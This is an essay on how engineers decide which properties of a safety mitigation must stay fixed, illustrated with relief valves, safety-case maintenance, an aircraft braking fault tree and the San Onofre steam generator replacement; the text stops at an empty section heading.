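# Which properties of a safety mitigation must stay fixed, and which may vary

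## Safety functions and the properties that deliver them

A safety mitigation is a device, software component, procedure or restriction used to reduce a particular risk. Examples include guard rails, circuit breakers and dosage limits. For AI systems, mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its inputs with a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) and restricting who may use it. The safety function of a mitigation is what it must achieve, stated without specifying how.

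A mitigation has many more properties than its safety function needs. It has dimensions, materials, settings, software versions, a supplier and a maintenance schedule. Most of these change over years of service as suppliers close, parts wear out and better designs appear, so somebody has to decide which properties must stay fixed. A property is safety-relevant if changing it could stop the mitigation from performing its safety function or invalidate the evidence that it does. It is incidental if it can vary within stated limits without doing either.

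US nuclear regulation has a concept similar to the first idea. Under eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the "critical characteristics" of a part bought on the open market are the design, material and performance characteristics that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. A part does not count as commercial, whatever its quality, if a buyer can check a critical characteristic only by inspecting the part during manufacture.

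### Five properties of a relief valve

Take an illustrative example, with invented numbers. A steel vessel holds steam. Its maximum allowable working pressure is 10 bar, and its designers accept a brief rise to 11 bar in an emergency. The worst fault they foresee is a supply valve that sticks open and pushes in 4,000 kg of steam an hour. A relief valve sits on top of the vessel. Its spring presses a disc against a nozzle until the steam pressure overcomes the spring; then the disc lifts and steam escapes. The valve has these properties:

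- opening pressure: 10 bar
- flow capacity: 5,000 kg of steam an hour, with the vessel at 11 bar
- spring material: carbon steel
- maker: Company A
- paint colour: red

Harrison (1983) wrote in *Typical Improper Repairs of Safety Valves* that the primary function of a valve of this type is to relieve enough flow to keep the vessel's pressure from rising more than a certain amount above the allowable pressure. Harrison ran the pressure relief department of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, the American body that certifies such valves. In the example, the function is to let out at least 4,000 kg an hour before the pressure passes 11 bar, and this description does not mention a spring.

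If the opening pressure is raised to 12 bar, the valve stays shut while the vessel goes past its limit. Lowering it makes the valve open sooner, but may bring the opening pressure too close to the vessel's normal operating pressure. Emerson, a valve manufacturer, advises keeping the operating pressure at or below 90 per cent of the opening pressure, and a vessel that runs at 9 bar would exceed that percentage with a valve set to 9.5 bar. Changing the opening pressure may also put the capacity figure in doubt, because makers design each spring for a narrow band of opening pressures, and Harrison warned that the wrong spring can restrict how far the disc lifts and so reduce the flow.

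Flow capacity is close to being the safety function. In Harrison's most alarming case, a valve leaked because steam had cut and deformed the nozzle. The repair firm fitted a plug into the nozzle, which stopped the leak but took away much of the valve's capacity to relieve pressure.

Whether the spring material is incidental or safety-relevant depends on the valve's surroundings. In dry indoor air, a different steel of the same stiffness would probably do just as well. If the same vessel stands beside a process that gives off acid fumes, a carbon steel spring corrodes, weakens and may break, so that the valve no longer opens at the pressure its owner set. A bench test on a new valve does not show how the spring will perform after three years in fumes. Test results also depend on the fluid used. Harrison noted that a valve for steam service may need to be set on steam, since air at room temperature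 does not make the parts expand as steam does. The permitted pressure rise varies too. Emerson's *Kunkle Safety and Relief Products Data Supplement*, a summary of the American boiler and pressure vessel code, gives 16 per cent above the allowable pressure for vessels with several valves, and 21 per cent where an external fire heats the vessel.

The maker's name does not affect how a valve works. If Company B built a valve to Company A's drawings, with the same care, it would relieve the same flow, but the test report is for Company A's valve. The National Board lets a manufacturer apply its capacity results to valves made at another of its own factories only if it certifies that the design is identical, uses the same production drawings, marks the place of manufacture on each valve and passes production tests there. A rival with a copy of the drawings cannot use this route.

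The red paint contributes nothing to the safety function and is not tested, so it may vary, but only within stated limits. Paint on the moving stem can jam it, and the colour matters if the plant uses red to mark valves that are due for inspection.

The list also omits maintenance, which is a property of the mitigation but not of the valve itself. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014) point out that engineers generally assume a constant failure rate when calculating the probability that safety equipment will fail on demand, and show that maintenance, or the lack of it, changes that probability for spring-operated relief valves. Extending the inspection interval from one year to five changes the mitigation even if nobody modifies the valve.

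### Four ways to specify a property

Once the vessel's owner knows which properties matter, the specification has to express them, and there are four ways to do this.

A specification can require an exact value, such as the spring in a particular row of the manufacturer's chart or a particular set of production drawings. It can also permit a range. Emerson gives a tolerance of 3 per cent either way for boiler valves set between 71 and 300 psi, so at the example's 10 bar (145 psi), a valve that opened anywhere from 9.7 to 10.3 bar would pass. A specification can also require an outcome, such as "keep the vessel below 11 bar", and leave the means open. It can leave some properties, such as the paint, unspecified.

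A safety requirement can lead to completely different equipment depending on whether it fixes the means or the outcome. A US rule calls for relief valves on certain positive-displacement pumps, which keep pushing liquid whatever the pressure ahead of them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, agreed that automatic shutdown interlocks could replace the valves, in an answer reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA’s position on flammable liquids (.106) and PSM (.119)*. It treated the missing valve as a *de minimis* violation, one too slight to pursue. In return, OSHA required the owner to design, install, operate and maintain the interlocks to a recognised engineering standard, so an owner who chooses interlocks has a heavier burden of showing that they work.

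That burden is why engineers do not write every requirement as an outcome. An outcome is a useful specification only for people who can test for it. According to Harrison, most valve repair firms had no equipment to measure capacity. They could adjust a valve until its opening and closing pressures were both within tolerance and still return it with too little lift, and so too little flow. Because they could not test the outcome, they had to keep the means fixed. Harrison's remedy was to have them follow the manufacturer's settings and check the lift against a stated minimum, because a valve that lifts far enough will typically pass enough steam.

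Another attraction of exact values is that people can follow them without understanding them. Harrison described repairers who ground a valve seat flat where the manufacturer wanted a bevel of 3 or 4 degrees, presumably because flat looked like an improvement. A mechanic who follows the drawing will keep the bevel even without knowing what it is for.

If everything is fixed, nobody can repair or improve anything without permission. The insurer AXA XL warns its clients that a large facility carries out so much maintenance that a system reviewing every action would soon break down. Cost is also a concern. In a 1995 rule, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recorded a petitioner's argument that a broader definition of "commercial grade item" would make prices and delivery times more reasonable without harming safety. The petitioner was asking for looser rules, and the argument is not evidence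 that safety would have been unharmed. But the underlying problem is real. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Quality Assurance for New Reactors* discusses what a vendor should do when a customer wants nuclear-grade approval for a part that has no safety function, such as packing or a gasket.

The effects of fixing too few properties are harder to notice. An overloaded review system creates a queue that people complain about, while a relief valve with the wrong spring looks normal until it has to relieve pressure. Harrison singled out springs that did not meet the manufacturer's specification and charts as the largest contributor to poor valve performance. He also worried that after several repairs by several firms, nobody could be sure that an earlier repairer had not put in an unsuitable part.

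### Safety cases and change control

An engineer might keep all these reasons in mind for a single valve. For anything larger, many industries write them down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, for example, sets out standard names for the parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pressure in this vessel will not exceed 11 bar". Smaller claims support larger ones, and evidence supports the smallest. In this case, the evidence is the report of the capacity test. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without proving.

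The valve's safety case assumes that the worst inflow is 4,000 kg an hour, that the air around the valve is not corrosive, and that someone inspects the valve every year. These assumptions are also validity conditions, meaning that the safety case holds only while they all remain true. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on published literature and talks with Rolls-Royce engineers, and found that many existing safety cases leave such assumptions implicit. Anyone who wants to know whether a change matters must then first work out what the safety case assumes.

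A change is a planned alteration of an approved design, setting or procedure, such as a decision to use stainless steel springs from now on. A deviation is a departure from the approved specification that leaves the specification unchanged. An inspector might discover a deviation by opening the valve and finding the wrong spring, or a manager might authorise one by signing a permit to run for a month with a substitute part. A deviation is not automatically dangerous. Under the nuclear definitions in eCFR, a deviation in a delivered part becomes a "defect" only if an evaluation finds that it could create a substantial safety hazard.

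Change control is the procedure that sets out who must assess and approve a change before anyone makes it. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected staff before start-up. These requirements don't apply to like-for-like replacements, which people treat as equivalent to the original. OSHA calls this "replacement in kind" and defines it as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification."

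The exemption is therefore only as reliable as the specification. Suppose the engineer who wrote the owner's specification for the relief valve chose an alloy that resists the acid fumes but, taking the fumes for granted, wrote only "steel spring, stiffness as charted". A carbon steel spring meets that specification, so workers can install it without review, even though it lacks the necessary corrosion resistance. AXA XL tells its clients that recognising a true replacement in kind takes knowledge of unstated but related factors as well as the design specification. OSHA partly addresses the problem in a different paragraph, which requires employers to make sure that spare parts suit the process in which they will be used. Neither the advice nor the requirement helps much if the person at the parts counter does not know about the fumes.

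The National Board must review any modification that affects the flow path, lift or performance of a certified valve, so whether a change needs review depends on its effect. Medicine regulators instead have manufacturers list certain conditions and report any change to them. The National Board also has an acceptance criterion, a test result fixed in advance that an item must reach before use. Its representative picks two valves from production, and each must relieve at or above its certified capacity. For each valve that fails, two more go to the laboratory, and if any of those fails, the manufacturer can lose the right to mark that type of valve.

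### Lost safety and lost evidence

The plugged nozzle put the vessel in danger. Company B's untested copy of the valve may leave the vessel as safe as before, but the owner has lost the reason for thinking so. Two questions therefore apply to any change: whether it reduces safety, and whether it removes the grounds for believing the system is safe.

Kelly and McDermid work through an example in which only the grounds for a safety claim are weakened. A computer-based trip system for a nuclear reactor has to respond within 5 seconds. Its safety case relies on an analysis of the program code, which gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and on tests in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. Later, somebody finds a flaw in the tool that performed the analysis. The trip system is as fast as before, but the analysis is no longer reliable evidence of its speed. The test results are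 still valid, and they give a safety margin of 2.6 seconds, which is the difference between the performance the mitigation has and the performance the argument needs. Kelly and McDermid think an engineer could accept the loss of the analysis and be left with a weaker argument, but they prefer rerunning it on a corrected tool.

Conversely, safety can decline while every document stays in order. Their example is a warning buzzer in train cabs, which the safety case assumes drivers will heed. If the buzzer sounds more often than it needs to, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption becomes false although no one has altered a component or a procedure. Change control would not detect this because there is no change to submit.

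The two answers can also differ when there is a margin. If the owner of the steam vessel fits a smaller valve, and a new test measures its capacity at 4,500 kg an hour instead of the old valve's 5,000, the vessel has less protection against a larger inflow than anyone foresaw, so in one sense it is less safe. But the claim that the valve can handle 4,000 kg an hour is as well supported as before.

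It seems right to ask Company B to test its valve before it is installed, even if nothing about the steel seems different, but wrong to call the valve unsafe in the meantime. The claim that nothing is different could be mistaken, and manufacturers have made mistaken claims about their valves before. In the 1930s, inspectors doubted the capacities that manufacturers stamped on their valves, so the National Board sponsored tests at Ohio State University. The tests showed large differences between the stamped and actual capacities, which led to certification by test. Delaying the valve also carries safety risks, particularly if the valve it would replace is already corroding.

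When evidence lapses, the test report is usually still true, but the inference drawn from it is unsupported. SCSC warns reviewers not to attack evidence that is valid in its own right when they really object to the inference. Company A's report remains an accurate account of Company A's valve, but it does not support conclusions about Company B's valve. For the same reason, certifiers keep test results together with a description of what they tested. The boiler rules reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature require capacity data for each design and size, with drawings of the construction. An entry in the National Board's *NB18 Report* (2024) lists a valve's certified flow alongside the date of its tests, the test medium and the form of its flow area.

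Software engineers can automate part of this bookkeeping. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of its inputs and their versions. In their example, a program that estimates the fuel level in a heavy vehicle has passed an analysis based on version 1.0 of its architecture. When an engineer merges two of the program's tasks, the architecture becomes version 1.1, and a tool could flag the analysis as out of date. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tried such a tool when they wrote the paper. The flag would mean only that the evidence is suspect, and an engineer would still have to find out whether the merged program is less safe.

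## An aircraft braking system: tracing a change through a safety case

An engineer can find out whether a change matters by tracing it through the safety case, from the claims, evidence and assumptions that depend on the changed property up to the larger claims that depend on those. If nothing in the argument depends on a property, the safety case gives no reason to keep it fixed. If a claim depends on the property but has a safety margin, the property can vary until the margin runs out. For some hardware, engineers can calculate that limit.

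### From a challenge to a repaired argument

Kelly and McDermid set out a five-step method for tracing a change. It uses a diagram of the safety case, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and other context appear beside the claims they apply to, and lines link each claim to its support.

The steam vessel can illustrate the steps. Suppose that its owner starts a new process nearby, and that the process gives off acid fumes.

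The first step is to notice that the safety case faces a challenge, which can be hard because a challenge can arise without anyone touching the equipment. Besides cases like the fumes, a regulator might add a requirement after an accident, a component might fail more often than the safety case predicted, or an owner might want to run a reactor beyond its planned life. Kelly and McDermid recommend collecting operating data routinely so that someone notices such challenges.

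In the second step, the engineer finds the item in the diagram that the challenge affects and puts a cross over it. In this case, the item is the assumption that the air around the valve is not corrosive.

The third step is to follow the lines from the crossed item. If it is a piece of evidence, every claim that relies on it is in doubt. If it is a claim, the doubt spreads to the larger claim above it, to the smaller claims and evidence below it, and to its fit with its context. A crossed assumption has the widest effect, because it applies to the claim beside it and everything beneath that claim. In the vessel's case, the claims that the valve opens at 10 bar and that the pressure will not exceed 11 bar are now both in doubt.

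These rules are designed to flag too much, and the engineer then decides which of the flagged items the change affects. For example, the fumes probably do not alter the flow of steam through the valve's nozzle, so the engineer might clear the capacity test. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for each decision, because wrongly clearing an item can hide all the damage to the parts of the argument that depend on it.

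The fourth step is to choose a repair. The engineer can weaken the claim, restrict the conditions under which it applies, find new evidence or alter the design. The vessel's owner, for example, might enclose the valve or fit a stainless steel spring. But a repair can also invalidate existing evidence. If the new spring has a different stiffness, the old test of the opening pressure no longer applies, so the engineer has to trace the repair as they did the original challenge.

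Last, the engineer restores the argument, working down from the highest damaged claim. For the reactor trip system, if a rerun on the corrected tool gave a worst-case response time of 2.9 seconds instead of 2.7, the engineer would keep the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds, restate the supporting claim, and cite the new results.

The 5-second claim still holds because it has a margin. Kelly and McDermid call such a margin a "crumple zone" because it absorbs the damage and protects the claims above. Independent evidence can also stop the damage from spreading, since a claim with two sufficient supports still holds if one fails, provided that the same fault does not undermine both.

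In another of their diagrams, doubts about an analysis of component failures spread upwards through four claims, until the claim that the system is acceptably safe is in question. But the diagram gives the system an estimated failure probability of 0.00013 a year against a limit of 0.001, so the estimate could be seven times higher and still be within the limit. Whether the doubts undermine the claim that the system is acceptably safe depends on how wrong the component figures are.

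### A fault tree for the brakes

In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat calculate how much less reliable each component could become before a safety claim fails. Their example is the braking system of a hypothetical aircraft from an aerospace industry guideline. A control unit reads the position of the pilot's pedals and sends commands to the wheel brakes. It has two channels, each with its own electronics and power supply. A switch selects between the channels, and a validity monitor reports whether the unit is working.

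A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works back through the failures that could cause it. Here the top event is a loss of braking commands caused by a fault in the control unit. The guideline limits the probability of this event to 33 in a million per flight. Jaradat and colleagues assumed the actual probability was about 1.5 in a million.

The monitor can wrongly report a fault, or the switch can stick between its two positions, and either failure alone can cause the top event. The other causes are eight pairs of failures, such as a fault in each channel, or a fault in channel 1 while the switch is stuck on channel 1. The table gives the probability of each failure and the highest probability the study allows for it if nothing else changes.

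| Failure | Current probability, per million flights | Highest allowed, per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor wrongly reports a fault | 0.8 | 32 |
| Switch sticks between positions | 0.65 | 32 |
| Electronics fail (each channel) | 150 | 145,000 |
| Power supply fails (each channel) | 67.5 | 145,000 |
| Switch sticks on one channel (each position) | 13 | 145,000 |

An engineer calculates the probability of the top event by multiplying the two probabilities in each pair, then adding the results to the probabilities of the two single failures. Addition is accurate enough when all the terms are small.

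If one failure's probability, p, varies while everything else stays the same, the probability of the top event is a·p + b. Here b is the contribution from all routes that do not involve this failure, and a is the probability that all the other failures needed for this one to cause the top event have also occurred. If the target is T, p can rise to (T − b)/a.

For the monitor, nothing else has to go wrong, so a is 1. The other routes add up to about 0.7 per million, so the monitor's failure probability can rise to 33 − 0.7, or about 32 per million, which is 40 times its current value.

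For the power supply in channel 1, either channel 2 must also be out of action, which has a probability of 217.5 per million, or the switch must be stuck on channel 1, which adds 13. So a is 230.5 per million, or 0.0002305, and b is about 1.49 per million. The formula gives (0.000033 − 0.00000149)/0.0002305, which is about 0.137, or 137,000 per million flights. Without the stuck switch, the formula gives the study's figure of 145,000.

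On either figure, a single power supply could become about 2,000 times less reliable and the system would still meet the target. For this hazard, the exact model of one power supply is therefore an incidental property within very wide limits, while the reliability of the monitor needs much closer attention. Jaradat and colleagues rank the failures this way and suggest that safety engineers then ask the system's developers which of the sensitive parts are likely to change.

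The calculation does not justify using a power supply that fails on one flight in seven. It covers only one hazard and one target, and such a supply would violate the aircraft's other requirements. It also represents the supply only by its failure rate, and a replacement with an excellent failure rate could still run hot or interfere with nearby electronics.

Jaradat and colleagues record each result in a safety contract, which consists of a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds. The contract for the monitor guarantees that the probability of the top event stays at or below 33 per million. It assumes that:

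- only the monitor's failure probability increases
- the increase stays within a stated limit
- the monitor's failure remains independent of every other failure
- the logic of the fault tree stays the same

The contract has a version number and a reference to the safety case claim it supports. If a new monitor meets the contract's assumptions, the engineer updates the failure figure and leaves the argument unchanged. If it does not, the contract is broken, and the engineer follows the reference to the claim that needs attention.

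The published contract mistakenly allows the monitor's failure probability to increase by 32.3 per million. That figure is the ceiling, and the correct limit on the increase is 31.5 per million. If the monitor's failure probability rose by the full printed amount, the probability of the top event would be about 33.8 per million, slightly above the target.

### Replacing both power supplies

These contracts allow only one component to get worse. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases* (Jaradat and Bate, 2017) presents a later version of the method, which divides the margin among the components in advance so that several can change. For example, the contract for losing channel 1 allows a probability of 1,018 per million, compared with 217.5 now. Engineers can divide the increase between the electronics and the power supply, or give it all to one of them.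 If the electronics stayed unchanged, the power supply's failure probability could rise to 868 per million.

Jaradat and Bate then suppose that managers ask for a different model of power supply in both channels, and they try three candidates.

The best candidate power supply fails 300 times per million flights, over four times as often as the existing model. The contracts allow a power supply up to 316 failures per million when the electronics share the increase, so the candidate is within the limit. The top event's rate rises only to about 1.65 per million. Engineers would have to replace the old supply's description in the safety case, but the design and the structure of the argument could stay the same.

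A candidate that fails 5,000 times per million flights violates the contracts for the individual channels. The claim about both channels failing together still holds because it has enough margin. The rate of the top event is now 28.1 per million, still below the target of 33. A third candidate, at 6,000 failures per million, raises that rate to 39.4, and the braking system then needs a redesign to meet its requirement.

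By the same arithmetic, the limit for a joint replacement is about 5,450 per million, roughly one twenty-fifth of the 137,000 limit for replacing one supply alone. The formula (T − b)/a does not apply to the joint replacement because it holds everything else constant, including the other channel. When both supplies get worse, the probability of losing both channels grows roughly with the square of the failure rate. An engineer who checked each supply separately against the single-component limit would have approved all three candidates.

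The result also depends on the manufacturer's failure figure for the new supply. If that figure is wrong, as the capacities stamped on relief valves once were, the calculation will not show the error.

### Guarantees between modules

Failure probabilities suit hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but software does not fail that way, so engineers need another method for changing it without reopening the whole safety case. In one approach, the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a team of specialists in software and safety assurance, divides a system into blocks and gives each block its own module of the safety case. Engineers write down what each block guarantees and what it depends on. A dependency-guarantee contract then matches one block's dependency with another's guarantee.

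Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, apply this to the fuel gauge in Scania trucks. One block estimates how much fuel is in the tank. It guarantees an estimate in a set format, provided that it receives the sensor reading, its port is available and its configuration is correct. Another block turns on a warning when the tank is below 7 per cent full. It depends on the estimate, but not on how the estimator produces it. The estimator currently uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that smooths out the effect of fuel moving in the tank as the truck climbs and turns. Engineers could replace the filter without changing the warning block's argument, as long as the guarantee still held.

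In the published example, the guarantee covers the existence and format of the estimate but not its accuracy. A separate requirement is that the gauge be within 5 per cent of the true volume, but the example does not work through it. An engineer who looked only at the published contract could therefore install a filter whose estimates were 20 per cent out without breaking any guarantee. The accuracy of the estimate, which the driver cares about most, would have changed, and the warning might come too late.

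Contracts between modules also work best for foreseen changes. The working group's process begins with a list of likely changes, so that engineers can draw the boundaries of the blocks around them. Jaradat and colleagues reuse Jaradat and Graydon's example of merging two software tasks. The engineers fold the warning task into the estimator to make room for a display of how far the truck can travel before its tank is empty. This removes a block. According to the study, the breakdown of two requirements changes, the warning block's module has to merge with another, and the argument about internal interfaces becomes suspect, along with a consistency check and a set of tests. A new filter would have stayed inside one module, but the merger crosses a boundary on which several arguments depend.

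### What the trace can miss

Tracing works only along dependencies that somebody has written down. The Ariane 5 rocket crashed about forty seconds after take-off in 1996, when its guidance software failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The code came from Ariane 4. Jaradat and colleagues think the developers assumed it would suit the new rocket because it had worked on the old one, so they focused on more complex parts. A check for modified components would not have flagged the code, because the rocket had changed around it while the code stayed the same.

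Automated tools do not solve this problem. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 methods, published between 2000 and 2020, for keeping safety cases up to date. They found none that handled a change in an assumption about the operating environment, so an engineer has to check by hand every argument that depends on that assumption. Most of the methods also flag items that the change does not affect. Only two quantify the impact. One is the method from the braking study, and Cârlan and colleagues note that it works only for hardware.

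A fault tree has a similar weakness, because it contains only the failures its analysts thought of. If they miss a mechanism, as happened with the replacement steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant, the calculated margin does not account for it.

The braking calculation also assumes that the two channels fail independently. Suppose engineers chose the supply that fails 5,000 times per million flights, and one in a hundred of those failures had a cause that affected both channels, such as a bad batch of parts or overheating in a shared compartment. Both supplies would then fail together on 50 flights per million, which exceeds the target of 33 before any other failure is counted. With the existing supply, the same proportion of shared failures would add less than 1 per million. So a shared cause that was harmless under the old design could make the new one miss the target, although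 the fault tree would look the same. The contract for the monitor lists independence as an assumption, but the 2017 contract for losing channel 1 does not mention it.

Several acceptable changes can also use up the same margin. The 5,000-per-million supply uses about 84 per cent of the margin between the original 1.5 per million and the target. This lowers the monitor's highest acceptable failure probability from 32 per million to about 5.7. If another team then approved a new monitor at 20 per million under the old contract, each change would pass its own check, but together they would exceed the target. Jaradat and Bate therefore add a step in which engineers recalculate the limits for every component after each change and update all the contracts. I doubt many organisations could do this reliably without one person or system in charge of the whole margin.

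### How engineers trace changes in practice

Published examples like these are small and tidy. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 97 practitioners in 28 countries about how they do this work on real systems. Aerospace was the most common field, followed by cars and railways.

When assumptions or operating conditions changed, 68 per cent of respondents traced the effects entirely by hand, for instance by reading documents and asking colleagues. The figure was 56 per cent for changes to safety cases and 32 per cent for changes to source code. Tracing was least automated for assumptions and operating conditions, whose neglect de la Vara and colleagues link to the loss of Ariane 5.

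Almost all respondents (96 per cent) had struggled on at least a few projects to determine how a change affected safety, and a third had struggled on most or all of their projects. More experienced respondents reported such problems only slightly less often. The problems were not markedly rarer with more automation either, which is a reason to doubt that better software alone would fix them.

About 29 per cent of the survey's respondents said that changes to other evidence had never affected their safety cases, or had done so on only a few projects. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that some companies are failing to keep their safety cases up to date. However, engineers may finish most of their changes before they write the safety case, or the changes may not affect its claims. The survey results cannot settle this, because the respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through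 LinkedIn, who reported what they did, and the researchers did not check whether their analyses were correct.

For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers at one company, in Sweden and India, who worked on an industrial control system with over a million lines of code. Before committing a code change, a developer had to answer 12 questions on a form, including which documents needed to change and which tests to rerun. The completed forms became part of the safety case.

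Borg and colleagues estimate that engineers spent 50 to 100 hours a year on this work. Estimates of the time for an average analysis ranged from five minutes, by one engineer, to a day or two, by others. They varied partly because the changes differed and partly because people counted different tasks, since investigating a fault overlaps with tracing the effects of its correction. But one senior developer said that even a quick analysis took an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste", which suggests that some people copied and pasted.

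The engineers' most common general complaint was that they struggled to see why the form mattered, or to persuade colleagues that it did. Others had trouble finding the right information among the many documents. One said he could not tell whether his answers were correct, because nobody else judged them. In describing their main difficulties, the engineers talked about identifying the affected requirements, documents and tests, and hardly mentioned the code.

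## San Onofre: steam generators replaced without a licence amendment for the design

Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of an American nuclear plant uses set criteria to decide whether a change needs the regulator's prior approval. Southern California Edison applied the rule to four new steam generators at its San Onofre plant and concluded that their design did not need approval. In January 2012, about a year after the last two entered service, a tube leaked, and neither of the plant's two reactors ran again.

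### Which changes need permission

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set limits and operating conditions to protect the public. Because they are part of the licence, the operator can change them only through a licence amendment. The operator must apply to the NRC, which gives public notice and lets people request a hearing. NRC staff then review the request and document their reasons for approving or refusing it.

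The final safety analysis report covers much more than the technical specifications. It describes the plant's design, construction and operation, and presents the analysis that supports its safety. The operator can change what the report describes without a licence amendment, provided the change does not require new technical specifications and meets none of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. At San Onofre, for example, the technical specifications contained the criteria for repairing a damaged steam generator tube, while the safety analysis report listed the computer programs engineers had used to analyse mechanical equipment.

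The operator first screens the proposed change. Identical replacements count as maintenance and are exempt. For anything else, the operator asks whether the change would adversely affect a function described in the report, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant can perform it. If not, the work can go ahead. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's inquiry into the San Onofre case, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor but only about five full evaluations.

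In a full evaluation, the operator compares the change with the eight criteria. Under the version of the rule that applied to San Onofre, adopted in 1999, it needed an amendment if the change would:

1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse
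4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not analyse
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or safety analysis

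The last criterion protects evidence, since using a different computer program does not alter the plant. An operator could still adjust part of a method if the results were conservative or essentially the same, or switch to another method if NRC had approved it for the intended application. The other criteria depend heavily on judgement. An inspector complained to the NRC Office of the Inspector General that "more than a minimal increase" had no numerical value.

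Passing these tests does not show that a design works. Under a separate quality-assurance requirement, called design control, the operator must have people other than the original designers check the design. Operators were supposed to finish that engineering work before turning to 10 CFR 50.59, according to industry guidance that NRC had endorsed.

### The old generators and the new

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot reactor water flowed through thousands of U-shaped tubes and boiled the water around them. The steam drove a turbine. The tube walls also had a safety function, because they kept radioactive reactor water out of the steam.

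The original generators were deteriorating, and Edison expected them to wear out well before the plant's licences expired in 2022. In 2004 it chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build replacements, as part of a project expected to cost about $680 million.

The replacements had the same height (about 20 metres) and upper diameter as the originals, and would run at the same reactor power. But each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, with a larger total surface area. When Edison briefed the NRC in 2006, it listed other improvements, including a different tube alloy, better material for the tube supports and a new design for the anti-vibration bars, which sit between the tubes to stop them shaking. Each generator weighed 23.6 tons more than the one it replaced.

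Edison divided the changes into three groups:

| Change | How Edison handled it |
|---|---|
| Tube inspection and repair criteria, and the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident | Asked NRC to amend the technical specifications |
| Three sets of calculation methods | Evaluated them itself and decided that no amendment was necessary |
| Physical changes to the generators | Screened them itself and decided that no full evaluation was necessary |

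NRC therefore reviewed part of the project. According to NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, Edison requested the amendments in June 2008 and NRC approved them a year later. The review covered the new figures in the technical specifications, but NRC did not have to approve the arrangement of the tubes and bars.

The full evaluation covered only methods of calculation. Engineers had replaced the program ANSYS with ABAQUS for one stress analysis and adopted a different method for calculating the effects of earthquakes on parts inside the reactor vessel. For an assessment of thinning tube walls, they had replaced one program with manual calculations, dropped another and combined several accident conditions into a single case. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" because it had already screened out the physical changes, and it answered "no"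 to the eighth.

### How the tubes wore out

On 31 January 2012, alarms alerted Unit 3's operators to a small leak, and they shut down the reactor. Edison estimated the radiation dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, or one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), a report by three senior NRC officials.

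The condition of the other tubes was more worrying. In Unit 3, over 100 tubes had worn significantly by rubbing against one another. Edison tested some of them under pressure, and eight failed (NRC, 2012), which meant they could have broken during certain accidents. In Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, inspectors found similar wear on two tubes and unexpected damage where tubes touched the bars that held the support structure in place. Edison plugged 1,317 tubes across both units, about 3 per cent of the total, according to a company press release cited by Fairewinds (2012), a consultancy working for the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Many were plugged as a precaution. In an early round of work on Unit 2, for example, Edison plugged 192 tubes, of which only six required it.

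Fluid-elastic instability caused the rubbing. When fluid flows past a tube fast enough, a small movement of the tube alters the flow in a way that pushes the tube further, so the vibration grows. Designers knew that the curved top of a tube could vibrate sideways, out of the plane of the U, and used anti-vibration bars to prevent it. At San Onofre, the tubes moved within the plane of the U, sliding along the bars until they hit their neighbours. Mitsubishi's investigation found that the bars did not press on the tubes firmly enough to stop this.

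Mitsubishi had also miscalculated the flow conditions around the tubes with its computer model, FIT-III, so the safety margin against instability was much smaller than the designers believed. The two units' design requirements did not differ significantly, but the rubbing was far more widespread in Unit 3. Manufacturing may partly explain the difference, since NRC (2012) announced that its inspectors had attributed the wear to manufacturing issues as well as faulty modelling.

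Designers have to prevent fluid-elastic instability because routine inspections offer little protection against it. The technical specifications required tube inspections, which worked well for slow corrosion and most wear. But Dapas and colleagues say that fluid-elastic instability can take a tube from first damage to failure in anything from a few days to a few months.

In October 2012, Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days before another inspection. The following April, it asked for an amendment to write the lower power limit into the technical specifications. Edison thus applied formally to reduce the reactor's power, although it had not done so to install a new design of tube bundle. In June 2013, before NRC had finished its review, Edison announced that it would retire both units. It gave no reason in its letter to NRC.

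### The dispute over the amendment

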